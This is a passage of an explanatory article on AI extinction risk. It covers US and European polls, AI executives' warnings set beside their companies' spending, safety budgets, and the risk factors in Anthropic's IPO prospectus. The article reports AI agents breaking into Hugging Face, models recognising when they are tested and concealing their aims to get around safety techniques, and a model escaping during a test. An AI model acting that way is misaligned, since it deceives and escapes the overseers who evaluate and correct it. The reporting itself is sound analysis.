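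Grace's first reason is hard to dispute. The second is true, but it doesn't follow that a minister needs a number. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a small burden and would be worthwhile whether the risk of extinction was 10% or 0.1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour several measures that would help in either case. But banning the development of more capable AI would delay new medicines and much else, so it might be justified if the risk was 10% and a mistake if it was 0.01%. The experts' estimates cover that whole range, and the methods for choosing between them are weakest for decisions like this one, which depend on them most.

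## What does the general public believe?

In September 2026, nearly three quarters of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Another pollster found that month that only about one in six thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions.

The lower figure comes from Public First, a London firm that surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines reported the total, 63%. The other 37% thought the risk was lower, saw none or had no opinion. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, so a repeat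 of the poll would very probably have found a majority too.

The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. In it, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

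CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This worry is much broader than extinction, since it would also include a model emptying somebody's bank account on its own.

### Why the figures differ

A person who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction might still say she is concerned about it because it would be so terrible, just as a parent can be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it hardly ever happens. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about the end of the human race, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those aged 65 or over. The two age groups differed less about how likely they thought it was. Perhaps young people worry more because they would lose more years of life.

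"Moderate risk" is also hard to interpret. The typical AI researcher in the surveys by AI Impacts gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and many people would call even a 5% chance of such an outcome a moderate or higher risk. So someone who chose "moderate" may agree with the typical researcher, or may have meant a much higher probability, such as 40%.

Even polls about likelihood can give different results. In a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). But in a 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "destroy humanity".

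The vaguer phrase may explain part of this gap, since some people might say humanity had been destroyed if civilisation collapsed but a few million people survived. The 2025 poll also included several other dramatic predictions, and majorities thought most of them were likely. For example, 60% thought AI would help to solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. At least 13% therefore thought both this and the destruction of humanity were likely (53 + 60 − 100). The two beliefs are compatible, but some people may have agreed with whatever prediction they were given.

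| What people said | Share | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | US adults, September 2026 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | US registered voters, May–June 2026 |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | US adults, November 2023 |
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% | US adults, 2025 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | US adults, September 2026 |
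| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | US adults, September 2026 |

Some answers may express a general dislike of AI more than a belief about extinction. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 38% said "very", the same share that gave that answer about human survival in September. Another YouGov survey, which didn't mention AI, asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were.

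Campaign groups sometimes add a condition to their poll questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants a ban on superintelligence, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to use proper safeguards could agree without being worried.

### Worry and priorities

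Few people rank AI among their top concerns. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. So most of those who named AI were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", which is probably too harsh. Someone who can't pay this month's rent may reasonably put the cost of living first, and voters may also doubt that any politician could do much about AI. The poll also predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now.

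Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a similar pattern in Britain, where climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%) all worried people more than AI did. But AI ranks much higher as a concern when people are thinking about the future. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026).

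### The change since 2023

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans already said AI could threaten civilisation (The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)). The 63% in Politico's poll is therefore weak evidence that fear has suddenly increased, though the two polls used different questions.

On 20 November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The answers were 18% very concerned, 25% somewhat, 24% not very and 23% not at all, with 11% unsure. Liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally concerned that year. Concern then rose, almost entirely among people who were not conservatives. By 2026 it had reached 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI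 ending humanity*.

A similar gap has opened in attitudes to AI generally. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 46% in 2023. Among Republicans, the share fell from 59% to 49%. People at the ideological extremes accounted for most of the change, while the views of moderates in both parties barely changed.

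Donald Trump may be part of the reason, since he dismisses fears about AI and wants America to win the race to build it. Conservatives also seem less willing to take the companies' word for the danger. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups might still accept new rules, because the six policies the firm tested were popular even among people who weren't worried about catastrophe.

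The gap is smaller in Politico's poll, in which 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative outlet, reports that 17% of each group called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Some of the difference from YouGov's result is to be expected, since each party's voters include many moderates.

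It is less clear how much the events of September changed people's minds. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports growing concern. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

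A poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, and few trusted either political party to manage it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). But people who think AI is developing too fast may be worried about losing their jobs rather than about human extinction.

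### Other countries

Public First also put Politico's questions to people in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, for a total sample of 12,407 including the Americans. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that 55% to 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were more pessimistic than the rest. Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026) puts the French share who saw at least a moderate risk at 62.3% and adds that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

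Surveys that ask about AI in general find more positive views. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, but only 35% of continental Europeans did. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% were neutral about the merits of AI or didn't know. Many of them probably have no settled opinion, and the wording of a question can greatly affect how such people answer.

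Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that is optimistic about technology, thinks people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience with it. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that about a third of the people in Politico's survey had never used AI software or had done so only very rarely. He has a point about what the public knows, but inexperience can't explain the fears of Hubinger or Irving, who have worked with the most advanced models for years. In any case, public opinion is poor evidence about the risk, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* says of Politico's poll.

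### People, machines and the companies

Americans are more afraid of people misusing AI than of losing control of it. When Quinnipiac University asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity. Another 33% chose autonomous AI agents, a large share for an idea that was mostly confined to specialists a decade ago. 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

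Only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none at all. Yet about half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible, since a person might think Altman is sincerely afraid of what he is building and trust him less for building it anyway.

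Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the choices offered. When Politico's poll offered two main answers, 48% of Americans said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

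Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind in exchange for safety.

### What one talk can do

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how people respond when they hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction in person. About 180 people came to a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. There was also time for audience questions. People could fill in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. It repeated AI Impacts' question, with the added assumption that companies went ahead largely unimpeded, and offered seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above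 95%.

Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments, though ten people are too few to say much about experts in general.

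The study is good evidence that the talk changed some people's answers that evening, but not that the change lasted, because nobody asked them again later. It had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and some people may have given a higher number to be polite. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than those who took both, the true effect was smaller than the study found. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

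The audience was unusual even for Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 Statement that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. When students polled Harvard undergraduates on the same sentence in 2024, only about 40% agreed. (In a national poll of American voters in July 2023, 70% did.)

### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

Many critics of the extinction warnings object more to the argument's effect on other people than to the argument itself. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who study the harms of language models, responded to the letter asking for a six-month pause. They said it was dangerous to be distracted by imagined utopias or apocalypses while companies were already exploiting workers and producing biased systems. Nature's editors made a similar complaint that June.

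The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about present harms such as bias, and others about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried the participants were about different dangers. If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction should have become less worried about present harms.

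Headlines warning that AI could cause human extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's present harms. People in every group were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed capacity for worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, which have limited space and time. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on biased hiring software, even if every member cares about both. A few headlines are also much less exposure than the months of coverage that followed the summer of 2026.

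### Protesters, churches and an unlikely alliance

Some worried citizens have become activists. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. It organises lawful protests and encourages its members to write to politicians. Another group, Stop AI, uses civil disobedience and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

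In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that lasted about a month. Two men held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked DeepMind to promise that it would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

Religious leaders have mostly focused on how AI affects human dignity, work and war. Dessewffy describes Pope Leo as concerned with preserving dignity in an age of all-knowing machines. The Vatican mentioned extinction in its January 2025 document *Antiqua et nova*, but mainly because of what armies might do with AI weapons. This concern is closer to misuse than to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

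The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Their support can make the danger known to people who would never read a technical paper.

Political opponents came together on 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's post, at the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* lists the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon as the two main speakers. Researchers, company insiders and other lawmakers also took part.

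Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, and that the public had had "virtually no input". A person could agree with this and still think that AI could never cause human extinction. This probably helps hold the alliance together, because its members can want to restrain the same companies without agreeing on what those companies might do to humanity. But it might also make the alliance fragile once somebody has to write a law, since rules against concentrated wealth would not necessarily keep a superintelligence under control.

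So far, street protests look much smaller than the polls might suggest. Fortune ran a photograph with its October report of people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety, and described them in the caption as "a small group".

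## What have the heads of AI companies said, and what have they spent?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both warned, before either had an AI company, that AI might end humanity. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a similar warning on his blog in February 2015. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December.

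The table lists some of what Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have said since 2015, next to what their companies or parent companies raised or spent in the same year.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Event meant | Money that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2015 | Altman | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction | OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion |
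| January 2023 | Altman | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Extinction, it seems | Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion |
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | A disaster for civilisation, including through misuse or war | Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion |
| October 2023 | Hassabis | Treat AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change" | AI's risks in general | Alphabet's capital expenditure was $32 billion |
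| March 2024 | Musk | "Some chance that it will end humanity", perhaps 10–20% | Extinction | xAI raised $12 billion |
| July 2025 | Hassabis | His p(doom) is "definitely non-zero" | Not defined | Alphabet's capital expenditure was $91 billion |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Not defined | Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in two funding rounds |
| September 2026 | Amodei | "We must slow the pace" | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Anthropic raised about $105 billion in November alone |
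| September 2026 | Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | Not defined | OpenAI sought $30 billion, later cut to $20 billion |
| September 2026 | Musk | "Dario is right" | Not defined | SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion |

The sums are not comparable because Alphabet, Google's parent company, also builds data centres for its search engine and cloud customers, and SpaceX also makes rockets.

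Musk's is the only percentage in the table that is for the end of humanity. Amodei's are often misreported. For example, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's 10 to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei explained in 2023 that the range combined models going wrong, people or states misusing them, and AI causing conflict between states, so his probability of extinction must be lower.

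### Changes in tone

Altman's public position has changed direction at least twice. At a conference in June 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark sounds like a joke, but his February blog post was serious, and in its sequel he asked governments to regulate superhuman AI.

In May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his 2015 sentence about the continued existence of humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that Altman hadn't given his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the 2023 Statement.

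In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. A month later, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and was cheerful about where it would lead, but he still listed alignment as the first problem to solve. His opinion of regulation had therefore changed more clearly than his opinion of the danger.

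Amodei became more outspoken as his company grew. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a profile from the summer of 2025, quotes him as wanting to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" because powerful AI was getting closer. He was angry that some people in Silicon Valley already called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61 billion at the time. A little over a year later, when they valued it at $965 billion, he asked the industry to slow down.

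Musk has sounded more resigned than either of them. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he wondered whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. He said it would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Hassabis has changed least. He has never offered a percentage, and he usually describes the danger as serious but uncertain. In January 2026 he told a Bloomberg interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and so controls Hassabis's budget, said on a podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he expected people to cooperate more as the danger grew, though that would help only if they recognised the danger early enough.

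### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but said progress would "still seem fast", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). He was asking for less than the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter or the ban in the 2025 one.

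Amodei's main argument was that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The value of that extra time depends on how close those capabilities are. Amodei also warned that month that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If he meant that kind of capability, a slowdown of one or two years would give researchers one and a half to three years instead of six to twelve months.

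He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither man committed his company to slowing down alone.

One weakness of the argument is that researchers often need the newest models to find out how those models misbehave. If a slowdown in capabilities also slowed alignment research, the extra time would be worth less. But evaluators can study an existing model for a long time before they run out of things to learn, so the extra time would probably still be of some use.

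On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies. The Council can impose obligations on states but has no direct authority over companies, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The speeches were therefore mainly useful for persuading those two governments, which could also slow AI development without the Council.

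### Executives who reject or play down the danger

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI was "so scary that only they should do it". In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with an "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He thought this didn't help governments or the public.

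Huang argued on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025 that much of AI's growing power goes into making it work better, for example by letting a model check its reasoning and do research before it answers. He compared this to carmakers using more powerful engineering to improve handling as well as speed. Models make fewer factual mistakes than they did in 2023. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not mistaken about the facts, and a system that reasons more carefully would also be better at pursuing an aim its developers did not intend.

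In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their behaviour "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and he acknowledged that it would raise "novel safety concerns". On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and that each company could decide for itself whether a model was too risky to release on schedule. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security as an example.

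Satya Nadella of Microsoft fits neither group well. He did not sign the 2023 Statement, although Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer did. Two weeks after it came out, WIRED published an interview in which he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because it could bring abundance to eight billion people. In February 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that companies' claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that much faster economic growth would be a better test.

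In the same interview, Nadella said he expected the law to keep AI under control, because a company can't deploy a system unless some person is legally responsible for what it does. This is a good reason to expect companies to be careful with products they sell, but it applies less well to a model that escapes during a test, before the company has decided to deploy it.

These three men mostly think the risk is remote, or that ordinary engineering, competition and law will deal with it, though none of them has said it is zero.

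### What the companies plan to spend

Executives' views about extinction don't predict their spending very well. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a total of about $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware, which reported the total, put the increase at 77%, from $410 billion the year before. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total has probably risen. Some of this money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the increase is for AI.

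Alphabet's Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 Statement, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not. Both companies' capital expenditure is now far higher than in 2023, when Alphabet's was $32 billion.

OpenAI rents most of its computing power. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported three months later that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The later figure covers a shorter period and is also lower per year, at roughly $120 billion instead of $175 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026.

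Adding these figures together could count the same money twice. When Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing power, Google may spend the money on data centres, and newspapers report both sums. The suppliers also invest in their customers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private deal in November. Nvidia invested even though Huang, who runs it, had publicly said that Anthropic's founder was wrong about nearly everything.

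### Spending on safety

Much less is known about what the companies spend on preventing a catastrophe. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In September, Anthropic disclosed that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July.

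Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it would be roughly $360 million, or about 2% of the company's revenue of $16.3 billion. That figure leaves out salaries, which are probably a large part of the cost, and one week in July may not be typical. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, since research that makes a model obey instructions better also makes it easier to sell.

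In a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Hinton and others asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, though it covers only computing power.

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. The public can therefore find out how much these companies plan to spend on data centres, but not how much of that will go to making AI safe.

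### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, contains the most detailed statement of the danger by any frontier company. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. The company published the prospectus on 26 October.

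Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to "risk factors", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if the systems were misused, weaponised, replicated or highly autonomous. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another version, in which the risks are to "society" and arise if companies don't develop and deploy AI responsibly.

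Both versions are conditional, and neither contains the word "extinction". The Los Angeles Times column and Nolan's article describe Anthropic as warning of extinction, which is a fair reading but not the only one, since "existential" covers more than extinction.

Some of the other passages are more informative because they describe problems that Anthropic already has:

- Models may recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".
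- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".
- Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- A flaw in a model that helps to build its successor might reappear in the successor, where it would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

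CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

When Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November, it added a warning to investors that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules about the safeguards that more capable models need. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The warning is about recursive self-improvement, or at least an early form of it, and Anthropic has the relevant data.

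### What a risk factor does

American law requires a company offering shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An unlikely event can be material if its effects would be large enough.

People who buy shares can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares if the documents filed for the sale contain a false statement about something material or mislead investors by leaving something out. The State of AI pointed this out in September, before Anthropic published its prospectus. Existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because nobody can sue a company under securities law over a worried essay that has nothing to do with its shares.

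Warnings also protect the company, because an investor who has read about a risk will struggle to convince a court that the company hid it. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists are common. But courts have found it misleading to describe something as only a possibility when it has already happened, which gave Anthropic a good reason to mention the summer's hacking incidents.

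The existential risk passage therefore shows that Anthropic thought the risk was too important to leave out, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is. Directors who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could have published the same sentence as directors who put it at 30%. After Hubinger's public estimate of over 10%, omitting the subject would have been legally dangerous even if the directors thought he was wrong.

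The legal protection matters only for disasters short of extinction, such as a cyberattack by Claude that made the share price collapse, because extinction would leave nobody to sue. Anthropic usually explained its risks by describing how an incident could damage its reputation or bring new regulation.

### Too extreme or too mild

Nolan called the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to sell shares. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to build more autonomous AI while admitting that capabilities could advance faster than safety.

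The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the share sale makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to build a "godlike super intelligence", a belief he compares to the rapture that some Christians expect. He was reacting to a leaked draft and focused more on the enormous costs it described than on its warnings. Anthropic's revenue since then makes his claim look too strong, because an investor could simply expect the company to sell a lot of software.

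Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the published document closely and thought Anthropic had understated the danger. He complained that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical faults. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it also played down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

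Mowshowitz was more troubled by the business plan. He took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic intends to "close the loop", its phrase for recursive self-improvement, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who knew Amodei only from his essay might be surprised by how central this goal is to the company's plans. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would also admit outside evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

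These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because the critics are comparing the prospectus with different things. It is extreme compared with an ordinary company's warnings about competition and lawsuits, but mild compared with what Anthropic's employees had written in September. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is much more alarming than a statement that advanced AI could pose risks if people misuse it.

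The number of pages about risk factors is weak evidence for either side. Many of the 93 pages cover matters such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, compared with 28% of the published version.

### Reconciling the computing contracts

News outlets published very different totals for the computing power Anthropic had agreed to buy. The Wall Street Journal reported around $450 billion, Reuters at least $518 billion and MarketWatch up to $807 billion. Anthropic had blacked out the total in the 26 October version, so reporters had to work from individual contracts or earlier drafts. Anthropic then gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

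| Total | Who gave it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $450 billion | The Wall Street Journal, October | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, mostly impossible to cancel |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Spending that Anthropic expected over a decade, from an earlier draft |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October | Firm commitments plus spending that may not happen |
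| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the Reuters and MarketWatch figures are not interchangeable. Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz also each got about $800 billion by adding up the contracts described in the prospectus. The Journal's total is lower mainly because the Journal counted cloud agreements, while the larger totals seem to include other contracts, such as chip leases.

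Anthropic's own total is the best one to use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030. That amount could be confused with the Journal's nearly identical figure, but it covers all commitments over about four years, while the Journal's covers cloud agreements over as many as ten.

Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, Musk's company, are worth up to $120.5 billion and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic's commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week before 2 November, about seven weeks after Amodei's essay.

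Companies may not yet have spent the money they have committed. By the end of June 2026, investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that was an accounting charge of about $94.3 billion that arose because the company had become more valuable. In the third quarter, it lost $567 million from its operations on revenue of $17 billion.

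But Anthropic's bills are about to grow quickly. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion it would take in if revenue stayed at the third quarter's level. It owes some of this even if it doesn't use the computing power. Amodei said in December 2025 that he dealt with this uncertainty by planning around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of the outcomes he considered possible.

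These contracts could make it harder, though not impossible, for Anthropic to slow down, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for them and customers may leave for a more capable model. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it could train new models more slowly and use the computing power this frees to run existing ones. It could also give more than 6% to safety research.

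### The sale of the shares

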